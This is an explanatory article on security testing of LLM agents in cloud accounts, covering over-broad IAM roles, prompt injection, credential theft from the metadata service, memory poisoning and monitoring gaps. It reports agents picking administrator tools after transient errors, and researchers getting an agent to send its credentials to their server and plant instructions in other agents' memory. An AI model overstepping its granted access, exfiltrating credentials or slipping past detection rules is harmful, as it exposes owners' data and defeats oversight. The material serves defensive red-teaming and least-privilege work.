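# Testing a cloud deployment of an LLM agent: excessive permissions, outbound network control and gaps in monitoring

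## How an LLM agent runs in a cloud account, and what a test examines

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data, run code or call other services. Many organisations run agents in a cloud account, on computers, storage and networks rented from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google or Microsoft. The same account often contains customer records and credentials for other systems, and the agent has its own identity in it. A security test examines that identity, the network around the agent and the cloud's records of the agent's actions. A red team, a group of people with the owner's permission to act as attackers would, carries out the test.

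### One request, step by step

In this example, a company's support agent answers customers' questions about invoices, which are stored as files in Amazon S3, an AWS storage service. The agent runs on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a managed agent platform where AWS supplies the machines and the company supplies the agent's code. Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine is a comparable service, and a company can also build the same setup on ordinary cloud machines.

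A customer signs in to the company's web application and asks why March's invoice is higher than February's. The application passes the question to the agent runtime, the environment in which the agent's code runs. According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, each user session has its own microVM, a small virtual machine with separate processor, memory and files, which the platform destroys when the session ends. The agent's code sends the question, the developer's instructions and a list of available tools to the model API, the address where a hosted language model receives and returns text. The model returns a request for a tool call, here to fetch the two invoices, and the agent's code, rather than the model, carries it out. The tool may be a small function that reads from S3 or a code interpreter, an isolated environment for running programs the model writes. The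 agent's code sends the result back to the model as text, and the loop repeats until the model produces an answer for the customer.

The identity, the network path and the record change from one hop to the next:

| Hop | Identity in use | Network path | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to application | The customer's login | Public internet, encrypted | The application's own log |
| Application to agent runtime | The application's cloud identity, or a signed token that identifies the user | Public endpoint, or a private endpoint in the company's network | AWS CloudTrail, the audit log: caller, time, source address, response status |
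| Runtime to model API | The runtime's execution role | The provider's model endpoint | Model invocation log, if the company has switched it on |
| Runtime to tool | The runtime's role for the call; often a separate role for the tool's own work | Inside the microVM, or through a gateway to another service | The tool's own log |
| Tool to storage | The tool's execution role | The S3 endpoint, by a private or a public route | S3 access records, if switched on |
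| Runtime or tool to an outside address | None that AWS checks | The platform's internet access, or the company's own network and its exit gateway | Network flow logs, if the company uses its own network and has switched them on |

An execution role is the cloud identity under which an agent or one of its tools runs, and a deployment usually has several. For example, AWS requires a separate role for the gateway that connects an agent to its tools. In *Effective Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Torkura (2026) lists other roles for document stores and for the functions behind each tool, and warns that if these components share a role, an attacker can move from one to the next. Torkura also notes that model invocation logging is off by default. Torkura's company sells attack simulations for this platform, but readers can check the default in any account.

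A request usually stops carrying the customer's identity around the third hop. S3 checks whether the tool's role may read a file, but it cannot check whether this customer should see it, so the company has to build that check itself. AWS states that AgentCore does not enforce the link between a session and a user.

### Identities, permissions and temporary credentials

Calls to AWS services pass through identity and access management (IAM), which decides which identity may do what to which resource. According to AWS's *How IAM works*, a request includes a principal (the identity making the request), an action (such as reading a file), a resource (the file) and circumstances such as the time and source address. IAM checks these against the policies that apply, which are short structured documents. IAM denies every request by default. A policy statement that allows the action overrides this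 default, but a statement that denies the action overrides any that allow it. An organisation can also set limits on its accounts that a role cannot exceed, whatever the role's own policy allows.

In words, the policy of the invoice tool might have two lines:

> Allow: read files.
> On: every storage bucket in the account.

Or it might have these:

> Allow: read files.
> On: the bucket that holds invoices.

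AWS writes the "every" in the first version as an asterisk, called a wildcard. The agent fetches invoices equally well under both versions, so the difference appears only when somebody steers it towards the payroll files, which only the first version allows it to read. The first version is an example of over-permission, which means that the identity has permissions its task does not need. These extra permissions enlarge the blast radius, which is everything that a compromised identity can read, change or run.

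Testers have to compare each permission with the agent's task, because a wildcard is not always a fault. The sample role in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* lets an agent publish performance metrics to any resource, but a condition limits those metrics to one category. The role also lets the agent call any foundation model and download any container image (a packaged program) that the account stores in one region. Both permissions are broader than necessary for an agent that uses one model and one image.

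A role has a permissions policy, as in the example above, which defines what the role may do, and a trust policy, which defines who or what may assume (take on) the role. For an AgentCore role, the trust policy lets the AgentCore service assume it only if the request comes from the customer's own account. Without such a condition, an outsider might get the service to use its access for them, a weakness called the confused deputy problem.

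A role has no password. According to AWS's *IAM roles*, whoever assumes one receives temporary credentials that last at most twelve hours. One role can also assume a second if both roles' policies permit it, so an attacker who compromises the first can also do whatever the second allows. Testers therefore follow each chain of roles to its end.

The agent's code gets temporary credentials from the metadata service, which a cloud machine reaches at an internal address. AWS's *IMDS credential provider* describes the version on ordinary AWS machines, and AgentCore's microVMs have an equivalent. Developers therefore don't have to store keys in their code, but AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code or actor inside the machine can obtain the role's credentials. This is true in every network mode, so cutting the machine off from the internet does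 not prevent it. A setting in AWS's *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration* restricts the machine to the second version of the service, which requires a session token. This stops some attacks that trick a program into fetching a single address, but it does not stop code that runs freely inside the machine.

The credentials are just text, so anyone with a copy can generally use them to call AWS from another computer until they expire, unless a policy restricts their use to a particular network.

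### Prompt injection, and why the test assumes it has worked

An outsider can steer the agent without breaking into anything by using prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material that a language model will process so that the model acts on them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides text in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. For the invoice agent, the text could be in a supplier's document or a customer's message. David C explains that a database can keep commands separate from data, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and has no inherent boundary between the developer's instructions and a stranger's. Developers can make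 injection harder, but David C thinks it may never go away entirely.

How often indirect prompt injection succeeds depends heavily on the model and the attacker. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind, because contestants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark, reports a higher average of 19.6% of undefended runs compromised, but its models include small and old ones such as GPT-4o-mini. Newer models do much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* cites figures from the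 developer, Anthropic, showing a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts on one general test and no successes in 129 browser scenarios.

Despite these large improvements, a patient attacker still has decent odds. In the competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts for every model. If attempts were independent, which is a crude assumption, an attacker with a 0.5% chance per attempt would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts.

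Testers therefore often begin from assumed compromise, meaning they treat the agent as already under their influence and examine what an attacker could do next. David C's advice to designers similarly treats the harm from an injected agent as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that, after six months of assessing agents, the company's red team concluded that nearly all models can be compromised with enough time and expertise, and that safeguards based on prompts or a second model acting as judge routinely fail. NVIDIA gives no counts, so this is practitioners' judgment rather than a measured rate. Assuming compromise also makes findings easier to reproduce, because the same injection may fail one day and work the next, while a role's permission to read a payroll bucket stays in place. The findings also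 hold if the trouble starts elsewhere, such as with a malicious software package or an employee who misuses the agent.

This approach measures how bad a compromise would be, but not how likely it is. The results also depend on how much control the testers give themselves. In one version, they can only talk to the agent and must persuade it to take each step. In a harsher version, they run their own code inside its machine, so the model can't stop them by refusing. The owner and the testers need to agree on the version and the limits of the exercise beforehand, because a weakness found in the harsher version may not be exploitable in the milder one.

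### Reach, contact and notice

From that starting point the testers ask three questions. What can the agent reach? Whom can it contact? Who would see it?

What an agent can reach in a cloud account depends on its roles and the data and services they give access to. Egress control is the set of rules on which outside addresses a workload may contact. An attacker wants a path to their own server for command and control (C2), the channel used to send instructions to a compromised system and receive data from it. Detecting an attack depends on people as much as logs, because logged activity can go unnoticed if nobody reads the record.

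The answers affect one another. If the invoice tool has the wildcard policy but its machine cannot reach the internet, an attacker can still have the agent read the payroll files, but must extract the contents through the agent's replies. NVIDIA's red team worked under this kind of restriction and found it slow, since they had to restart the session whenever the agent began refusing. Even so, they often got credentials out through the chat window.

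If the network is open, the attacker can copy whole buckets, and can also take the role's temporary credentials and use them from a computer elsewhere. The company's egress rules don't apply to that computer, so a few minutes of open outbound access can extend the compromise from one microVM to everything the role can access. If the role can access only invoices, the damage is still serious but limited to those invoices.

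Both cases are worse if the attack goes unnoticed, because the attacker can keep coming back. The user is unlikely to raise the alarm, since most of the successful attacks that Dziemian and colleagues collected were required to leave no trace in the agent's final reply. Detection then depends on the defenders' monitoring, which a narrow role also helps. detection.fyi's published rule *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* raises an alert when an agent's role calls an AWS service it has not called before, because such roles normally use only a few. The invoice tool already reads from S3, however, so under the wildcard policy an attacker could steal data from the payroll bucket without using a new service or triggering the rule. Under the named policy, IAM would refuse the attempt, and David C recommends watching for such failed calls as an early sign of an attack.

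A deployment test differs from a test of whether a model can be talked into harmful answers. Anthropic's September 2026 report on its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models describes a test of the second kind. A second model plays users who pursue a harmful aim over a long conversation, and graders record how often the tested model responds appropriately, on subjects from violent extremism to self-harm. A perfect score on that test would reveal little about the invoice agent, because reading a file and sending it to an address is ordinary work, and whether it does harm depends on whose file it is and who receives it. The results of a deployment test also apply to only one account and can go out of date as soon as an administrator edits a role, whereas a model's scores describe the model wherever it runs.

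### What the provider secures and what the customer must

AWS documents which responsibilities are its own and which are the customer's. AWS is responsible for isolation between microVMs, patches to the operating system's kernel, the physical network and the availability of the service. The customer is responsible for access controls, network configuration, the agent's code and libraries, matching sessions to users, preventing prompt injection, and everything that runs inside the microVM. AWS also offers a ready-made harness, the code that runs the loop between model and tools, but notes that it adds no security layer of its own, so using it does not change this division.

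All three questions thus fall mainly on the customer's side, and a red team can answer them without attacking the provider's isolation. Default permissions are the awkward case, because the customer is formally responsible for them from the first day even if nobody at the company chose them. AWS tells customers not to use in production the policies that its command-line tool generates, because they grant broad access and are meant for development and testing. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the roles AgentCore's starter toolkit created automatically held privileges across the whole account.

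## Measurements of permissions granted but not needed

To measure over-permission, a tester has to list both what a role may do and what its task needs. The role's policies give the list of granted actions, once the tester has expanded every wildcard into the individual actions it covers. The list of needed actions is harder to get. Testers either use static analysis, which means reading the program's source code without running it, or search usage logs for the actions the role has called so far. The excess share expresses the gap as a fraction:

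> excess share = (granted − needed) / granted

A role that holds 12 actions and needs 3 has an excess share of (12 − 3) / 12, or 75%.

### What a count of actions hides

The formula gives every action the same weight and ignores how many resources each action reaches. Suppose one of the 3 actions the role above needs is reading secrets, and it can read all 200 passwords and keys in a company's secret store when its task needs only one. If an administrator deletes 8 of the 9 unused actions, the excess share falls from 75% to 25%, but an attacker who takes over the role can still read all 200 secrets. If the administrator instead only limits the role to the one secret it needs, the excess share stays at 75%, but the attacker can read just that secret. Limiting access to secrets probably reduces the potential damage more, because each of the other 199 might open another system. The main exception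 is a role with an unused action that is dangerous in itself, such as rewriting its own policy.

Testers can count pairs of action and resource instead. The secret-reading permission then amounts to 200 pairs, of which the task needs 1, so its excess share is 99.5%. This measure is closer to the real danger, but it still counts a company logo the same as a payroll file. An excess share helps testers find roles that deserve a closer look, but somebody still has to read the policy.

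### PrivLess: 789 serverless applications

In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) measured excessive permissions in 789 serverless applications with a program they named PrivLess. A serverless application consists of small functions that the cloud provider runs on demand, so the developer manages no machines. These are ordinary applications, such as a photo library and a restaurant ordering service, not agents.

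Yeboah-Duako and Datta chose applications from public code on GitHub that were built with the Serverless Framework. This deployment tool lets developers write the IAM policy into the application's configuration file, so the researchers could compare policy and code without access to anybody's account. Of 2,244 AWS applications in languages PrivLess handles, 886 had a function with a policy. The analysis failed on 97 of those, which left 789 applications with 1,293 functions.

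PrivLess infers which permissions each function needs by using a table that links every call in AWS's programming library to the permission it requires. AWS publishes no complete table of this kind, so PrivLess builds one from six kinds of evidence, including naming conventions and AWS's list of valid actions, and gives more weight to the more reliable kinds. It then traces each function's code, including any helper code the function calls, and looks up the permission for every AWS call it finds.

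PrivLess then drops any inferred permission that the developer's policy does not grant, because it assumes the application already works. It also restores some granted permissions for which it found no call, since the platform may need them for background work such as writing logs. It restores a permission only if the function already uses that service, no other function in the application makes the corresponding call, and the permission fits the function's pattern of reading or writing.

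PrivLess found excess permissions in 376 applications, or 47.7%. Across the whole sample, developers had granted 538,390 permissions, but the code needed only 1,896, so 99.65% were excess. Most of this excess came from the 184 applications with wildcards in their actions. They held about 2,900 permissions each on average, against 15 for the others, and accounted for roughly 98% of all permissions granted. For applications without wildcards, PrivLess reports an excess of 62%. The median application held 9 permissions, and the median number needed was 1.

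The excess of permissions was larger when an application's functions shared a policy. It was 74% in the 699 applications that ran all their functions under one common policy, and 41% in the 52 that gave each function its own.

Resource wildcards were much more common than action wildcards. They appeared in 630 applications, 354 of which allowed at least some actions on any resource in the account. The excess share counts only actions, so the headline numbers omit access to unneeded resources, such as the 200 secrets in the earlier example.

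Yeboah-Duako and Datta also report that 18.8% of applications had privilege-escalation permissions they did not need, which could help an attacker obtain more powerful permissions. This figure is doubtful. In the detailed results, it corresponds to 93 applications that hold such permissions, 19 of which need them, but 93 of 789 is 11.8%. The percentage may refer to a smaller group, since 93 is 18.8% of about 495. PrivLess also sorts permissions into threat categories by keywords in their names, which is a rough guide to what an attacker could do with them. A firmer result is that 12 applications could interfere with monitoring, for example by switching off an audit log or deleting alarms, and none needed to.

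### How far to trust the figures, and how far they apply to agents

PrivLess misses calls that go through some third-party libraries or directly to a web address, which makes needed permissions look excessive. To check for this, Yeboah-Duako and Datta tried to deploy five of the applications with the original policy and again with the reduced one. One application would not deploy. On real AWS, 21 of the other 31 functions behaved the same under both policies, and deployment problems blocked nine more. Six of the 21 failed both times, so they give little evidence about whether the reduced policy was sufficient. The test was small, but it is encouraging that across AWS and a local emulator, the researchers traced only one failure to a permission that PrivLess had wrongly removed.

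A bigger worry is that the study counts permissions inconsistently. The photo library's policy gives 29 permissions to each of 18 functions, or 522 grants. The study compares these grants with the 22 distinct permissions needed and reports a 95.8% reduction. But the reduced policy gives all 22 permissions to every function, which makes 396 grants, so the number of grants falls by only 24%. The overall figure of 99.65% is also too high if it compares grants with distinct permissions. The paper also gives two averages for the number of permissions granted, 419 in the introduction and 683 in the results.

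But the 47.7% figure may be too low. Only 59% of the applications with action wildcards counted as over-permissioned, although the rest seem unlikely to need everything their wildcards allow. The wildcards visible in the policies show that over-permission was common in this sample, but the exact percentages are much less certain.

The results apply best to the functions behind an agent's tools. The invoice tool could easily be a serverless function written by the same kind of developer. Even for these functions, public projects on GitHub may differ from those in a company's private account, where a security team might review policies.

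Methods that analyse source code work less well for an agent with a code interpreter, because the model writes its programs during the session. PrivLess would find almost no calls to analyse beforehand and would report nearly every permission as excess, even those the agent needs. An agent's needs also change from one request to the next. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials covering every tool its role might need. A permission the agent needs for some of its work can therefore be excessive for a particular request. Measuring the excess for each request would give a figure at least as large as measuring it across all the agent's work.

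### Which tool an agent picks

A policy limits what an agent can do, but within those limits the agent chooses its own tools. It may use a database administrator's tool for a job that an ordinary form would handle. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing agents how much privilege each tool has changes that choice. They ran eight models through ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 simulated tasks introduced in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026).

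Each task comes with three ordinary tools and three powerful ones, and any of the six can complete it. In one task, the agent has to change an employee's manager. The ordinary tools go through the personnel system, with its checks and notifications, while one of the powerful tools writes directly to the employee database. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, and a second call succeeds. The agent has five turns.

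Parkinson and colleagues tested the agent under several conditions. In one, they gave it no guidance. In another, they told it to use the least powerful sufficient tool and to retry before moving to a stronger one. In a third, they labelled each tool's description with its class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. A fourth combined the instruction with the labels, and a control used irrelevant labels that gave each tool's typical response time.

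The benchmark's own measure counts only premature use, where the agent calls a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Parkinson and colleagues also counted any use of a powerful tool, since a retry would always have worked. The table shows the percentage of tasks for six of the models:

| Model | Premature use, no guidance | Any use, no guidance | Any use, instruction and labels | Finished with ordinary tools only, no guidance | Finished with ordinary tools only, instruction and labels |
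|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 | 87.7 | 67.5 | 11.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 77.2 | 39.3 | 18.8 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 62.9 | 51.3 | 3.9 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 87.3 | 57.0 | 5.5 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 16.0 | 2.4 | 50.9 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 7.9 | 3.3 | 11.9 | 20.0 |

Labels alone reduced premature use by up to 19.3 percentage points, while the irrelevant labels did not significantly reduce it on any model. On four models, however, most of the improvement was a delay, because the agent tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one anyway. Adding the instruction prevented more of these cases. Claude finished few tasks because it usually stopped after three errors and reported the problem, which is arguably what an owner would want.

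Tool errors caused most of the use of powerful tools, at least by the two smaller Qwen models, which were also tested without errors. Qwen3-30B-A3B used a powerful tool in 6.1% of tasks when every tool worked on the first try, and in 87.7% when the ordinary tools failed first. Temporary errors are routine in a cloud account, so the 87.7% figure is probably more relevant.

In the original experiments by Yang and colleagues, six of eleven models used a powerful tool prematurely in more than 30% of tasks. Cloud and server administration was among the worst areas. General safety training did not reliably help. One method cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices from 64.9% to 27.0%.

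These rates depend on the setup. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same tasks, Yang and colleagues measured 55.9% and Parkinson and colleagues measured 12.9%. The tools are simulated, and the labels separated powerful from ordinary tools perfectly, which real labels would not. Most of the models are well behind the current best, but *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes another benchmark, FORTIS, which measured substantial over-privilege among ten models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the problem persists in somewhat newer models.

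An agent's habit of choosing tools with fewer permissions offers little protection once an attacker controls it, because the attacker then chooses the tool. The experiments matter more for accidents and for anyone who uses logs to determine which permissions an agent needs. If an agent switches to an administrator's tool after a timeout, its logs will include the use of administrator permissions. A defender who removes only unused permissions will then keep them, even if the task didn't require them.

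### Systems that work out a smaller set

Some systems calculate which permissions a task needs and refuse the rest. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, built one for agents that connect to services such as Gmail and Slack. These services group their operations into scopes, which are bundles of permissions that a user approves together. The agent submits a plan of its calls, and MiniScope picks the cheapest set of scopes that covers them:

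> minimise the sum of cost(s) × x(s) over all scopes s, so that at least one chosen scope covers each planned call

Here x(s) is 1 if the system chooses scope s and 0 otherwise, and the cost is the number of operations the scope allows. The calculation is needed because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of 37 operations are available through more than one route. MiniScope then asks the user to approve any new scope and blocks calls outside the approved ones. In tests on ten real services with artificial requests, MiniScope increased running time by 1–6%.

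Zhu and colleagues compared MiniScope with language models that chose the scopes themselves from the same information. Commercial models found the best set in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* found a similar weakness on 120 tasks in which models wrote file permissions for a coding agent. The models often left out permissions the task needed and granted others it did not, and longer reasoning did not fix this. Results improved when the model first drafted a policy broad enough for the task and then checked each entry. A model asked to write an agent's IAM policy is likely to make both kinds of mistake.

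Zhu and colleagues also examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, and found six that requested more permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations but needed only 32, so 36% were unnecessary. Its Google Calendar connector requested scopes covering 12 operations but needed only 5, so 58% were unnecessary. Both connectors could change or delete data, although ChatGPT presented them as read-only. These figures are from 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since.

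MiniScope does not stop an attacker from misusing a scope that the user has already approved. For example, an agent with permission to send email can still send it to the wrong person. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes PAuth, a system that ties approval to the details of an operation, such as the recipient, as well as its type. In the paper's tests, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call. A cloud policy can similarly limit an operation to one named bucket.

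All these calculations assume that a task has one smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found several minimal sets, each allowing different operations, for about 30–33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface to its customers' mail, files and calendars, and for 3.2% of tasks on Google's services. The excess share can therefore depend on which sufficient set the tester treats as needed, and the set with the fewest permissions may give access to more sensitive data than another.

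### Source code, usage logs and access analysers

Static analysis and usage logs miss different needed permissions. Static analysis can find a call that runs once a year, because the call is in the code, but not one that an agent composes at run time. Logs record such a call once the agent has made it, if the right kind of logging is on, but they don't show rare work that hasn't happened yet. If the invoice agent corrects tax records every January, a defender who trims its role based on the summer's logs will break that task.

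The methods can also overstate what an agent needs, because source code may contain calls that are no longer used, and logs include whatever an attacker or a careless agent has done. The permissions that are safest to remove are those absent from both the code and a long run of logs. For an agent with a code interpreter, the defender has to rely mostly on logs and should expect to restore a few permissions later.

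*Aletheia* (2026) tests experimentally which permissions a coding agent needs. It runs a task with all the requested permissions, then runs it again from the same starting point with one permission removed, and applies the same tests to both results. If the restricted run passes, the agent probably did not need that permission. This method works even when the agent writes its own code, and it lets the agent try another approach after a refusal. But it covers only the tasks that somebody thinks to run. It can also mislead when two permissions are interchangeable, because the task still passes with either one removed but fails without both.

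AWS's IAM Access Analyzer automates part of the log-based approach. It lists roles, keys and permissions that nobody has used within a period the customer sets, and it can draft a narrower policy from CloudTrail records. It also flags resources that identities outside the account can reach. Yeboah-Duako and Datta point out that such tools examine deployed configurations, so they warn about excess permissions after the role already has them. This is a particular problem for the broad default roles of agent platforms.

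The analyser also doesn't take the agent's task into account. If the invoice tool reads from S3 every day, the analyser counts its permission to read files as used, even if the policy also covers the payroll bucket. A clean report doesn't mean that the used permissions are harmless. The secret-reading role from the earlier example might use all of its remaining actions every day and still expose 199 secrets that it never needed.

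Defenders can also remove too many permissions. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict security policies that restricted credentials and network access, among other things. The effects on performance and cost varied by model. An owner who narrows a role should therefore rerun the agent's normal work, including rare jobs, before relying on the new policy.

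## Experiments on the default roles of managed agent platforms

Managed agent platforms can create an identity for an agent, so its owner can deploy it without writing a policy. Researchers have tested several of these default identities by deploying agents in their own accounts, taking control of one and using its permissions to gain as much access as they could. Unlike a count of surplus permissions, these experiments show what an attacker can do with them.

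Most of these researchers work for companies that sell protection for cloud accounts or agents, so they have a reason to present their findings dramatically. But the core findings come from lines in a policy that anyone with an account can read.

### Agent God Mode

In April 2026, Unit 42 published a study of the AgentCore starter toolkit, a command-line program that AWS supplied for deploying agents quickly. One command creates the agent's runtime, a memory store, a repository for its container image and an execution role. Unit 42 deployed an agent this way, read the role's policy and tested what an attacker who already controlled the agent could do.

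Many of the actions in the policy were ones an agent could plausibly need, such as reading its own memory. The trouble was that wildcards extended them to other agents' resources:

| Resources covered | What the grant allows | What limits it on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Agent memory, which holds past conversations and context | Read or alter any agent's memory in the account | The attacker needs the memory's identifier |
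| Code interpreters | Run code in any interpreter in the account | The attacker gains little unless the interpreter has a stronger role |
| Container images | Download any image in the account, including other agents' source code | The attacker can copy the program but not the data it handles elsewhere |
| Agent runtimes | Send requests to any agent in the account | The other agent may refuse, or have no useful tools |

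Unit 42 called the combination Agent God Mode. The grants are more dangerous together because one can expose the identifier needed to exploit another. A memory identifier ends in a random-looking string, so an attacker would struggle to guess it. Unit 42 used the agent's role to download a second agent's image and found the identifier in a settings file there. With that identifier, the memory grant would let an attacker read the second agent's conversations or plant false ones. An attacker can also use the source code in the image to learn which tools an internal agent has, and therefore what to ask it for.

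A reviewer who looked at each grant separately could reasonably consider the memory wildcard a minor fault, because the identifier is secret. An excess share has the same limitation, because it counts permissions without accounting for whether one makes another usable.

Unit 42 reported its findings to AWS on 17 November 2025. AWS asked for more details on 14 December and sent clarifications on 28 January 2026. It told Unit 42 that the automatically created roles did not follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". AWS also added a warning to its documentation that these roles were for development and testing.

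### Gaining privileges through a tool's role

The code interpreter grant is easy to underestimate because code run in an interpreter uses the interpreter's role rather than the agent's. Suppose the invoice agent's role can read only the invoice bucket, but the finance team has an interpreter whose role can read payroll. If the invoice agent may run code in any interpreter, an attacker can use it to run code in the finance team's interpreter and read the payroll files. IAM allows this because the request comes from the interpreter's role, which has permission to read those files.

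Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* explains that whether an agent gains privileges by running code depends on how the customer sets up the interpreter. AWS's ready-made interpreter includes a command-line tool for calling AWS but has no credentials, so an agent that runs code there can use only credentials it already has and gains no privileges. Customers can also create custom interpreters and give each one an execution role. An agent that can run code in one of these gains the permissions of the interpreter's role.

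Following chains of roles will not reveal this path. The invoice agent never assumes the interpreter's role. AgentCore assumes it, and the agent merely asks AgentCore to run some code. Neither role's policy mentions the other. Testers therefore need a wider definition of reach:

> reach(role) = what its own policy allows + the reach of every role behind a tool or agent it may run

This is a fair measure of the danger for an interpreter, because the caller chooses the code it runs. It is an upper limit for another agent, because the attacker still has to persuade that agent's model unless they can bypass it.

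BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* describes a way to run commands on an agent's machine without going through the model or its guardrails. An AgentCore permission called InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand lets its holder run these commands with full administrative rights. BeyondTrust used it to obtain the credentials of an agent's execution role. Access to the agent's chat isn't enough for this attack, because the attacker needs a cloud identity that holds the permission, such as a developer's stolen login or another workload's role. But the permission is easy to grant by accident. Any policy that allows all AgentCore actions includes it, as does AWS's ready-made policy for full access to AgentCore.

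BeyondTrust also distinguishes between attacking an existing agent and creating a new one. An attacker who targets an existing agent is limited to that agent's role. To create an agent or tool with a role of their choice, the attacker needs further permissions, including iam:PassRole, which allows an identity to pass a role to an AWS service. The attacker can then choose the most powerful role that they may pass and that AgentCore may assume. Such a role is therefore dangerous even if no agent currently runs under it.

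### AgentCorruption

Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, announced an attack chain called AgentCorruption that began with a chat message. Zenity Labs published the research on 8 October 2026, and Cornelißen (2026) describes it in detail in *AgentCorruption*. The researchers built a simple AgentCore agent with a general tool for making web requests. They asked the agent in the chat to fetch its credentials from the metadata service and send them to their server, and it did. The attack also worked with a tool for running shell commands.

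The researchers then used the credentials from their own computer. The default role applied to AgentCore resources throughout the region, meaning the group of AWS data centres where the agent ran. With it, the researchers could:

- list every agent and memory identifier in the region from the names of log groups
- download the agents' container images and source code
- call internal agents that the owner had never meant to make public
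- read other users' private conversations
- alter conversation histories and long-term memories
- retrieve keys and other secrets for connected services

The first item weakens one possible fix for Agent God Mode, which is to block access to other agents' images. If log names reveal memory identifiers, those identifiers are still exposed after that access is blocked. The reliable fix is to limit the memory permission to the agent's own memory.

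The change to long-term memory could outlast the stolen credentials, which expire within hours. The researchers planted entries that made other agents fetch and follow instructions from an outside address before every reply. These agents would still look to users like trusted company agents. Defenders therefore have to inspect the memory of every agent the role could reach, as well as revoke the credentials.

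The attack required the agent to have a tool flexible enough to query the metadata service, a route to the researchers' server, and the broad default role. An agent that could only look up invoices by number would have been much harder to exploit. If the role had been narrow, the attacker could still have stolen the credentials, but could have done little with them that the agent couldn't already do.

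The dates reported by Unit 42 and Cornelißen show AWS changing the metadata service first and the default role months later:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | Unit 42 reports the toolkit's roles and the metadata weakness |
| 25 December 2025 | Zenity reports access to the metadata service |
| 12 January 2026 | Zenity reports the broad default role |
| 14 February 2026 | AWS makes session tokens mandatory for newly deployed agents |
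| 25 February 2026 | AWS tells Zenity it is working on the cause |
| 12 April 2026 | AWS closes Zenity's first report as "informative" |
| 22 June 2026 | Zenity finds the default role's permissions unchanged |
| 29 September 2026 | Zenity finds the role much narrower |

By the September check, the role could no longer call other agents, read private conversations or use AWS's secrets store, and AWS had tightened other permissions. Zenity doesn't know the exact date of the change, but it came between 161 and 260 days after Zenity reported the role.

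AWS's new defaults probably don't fix existing deployments. When the AgentCore console creates a role, it also creates a policy in the customer's account, and a later change to AWS's template would not normally update it. An agent deployed in spring 2026 may therefore still have the permissions that Zenity exploited.

### The Vertex AI "double agent"

Unit 42's *Double Agents*, published in March 2026, reports a similar experiment on Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine. The researchers built an agent with Google's development kit, gave it a tool designed to reveal its credentials and deployed it. They wrote the agent's code, so they started with more control than Zenity did. The closest real case is a company that deploys an agent from an untrustworthy source, or one to which its own developer has added hostile code.

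The agent ran under a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages so that one of its services can access a customer's resources. Google provides one per product in each project (roughly equivalent to an AWS account). Agents that keep this default therefore share an identity, so a permission granted for one is available to the others.

Unit 42 could use the service agent's credentials to list and read every storage bucket in the customer's project. For a company like the one in the invoice example, this default would be worse in one respect than the AgentCore toolkit's, because an attacker on Google's platform could immediately read payroll files in ordinary storage. The wildcards that Unit 42 found in the toolkit's role covered other agents and their images, so an attacker there would need a further step to reach those files.

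The credentials also worked on some of Google's own resources. Unit 42 downloaded restricted container images that form the core of the service and found deployment files in a separate project that Google manages for the agent. One file contained the name of a restricted internal bucket, but Unit 42 could not open it with the credentials. Google told the researchers that controls prevent the service agent from changing the production images. An attacker could therefore study Google's code, but could not insert malicious code into other customers' agents by changing those images.

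Unit 42 also criticised the default OAuth scopes. OAuth is a system for giving a program limited access through a token, and a token's scopes say which services it can be used with. The agent's token had scopes for Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not edit them. Scopes alone don't open anyone's mailbox, however, because both layers have to allow a request:

> access = covered by the token's scopes AND permitted to the account

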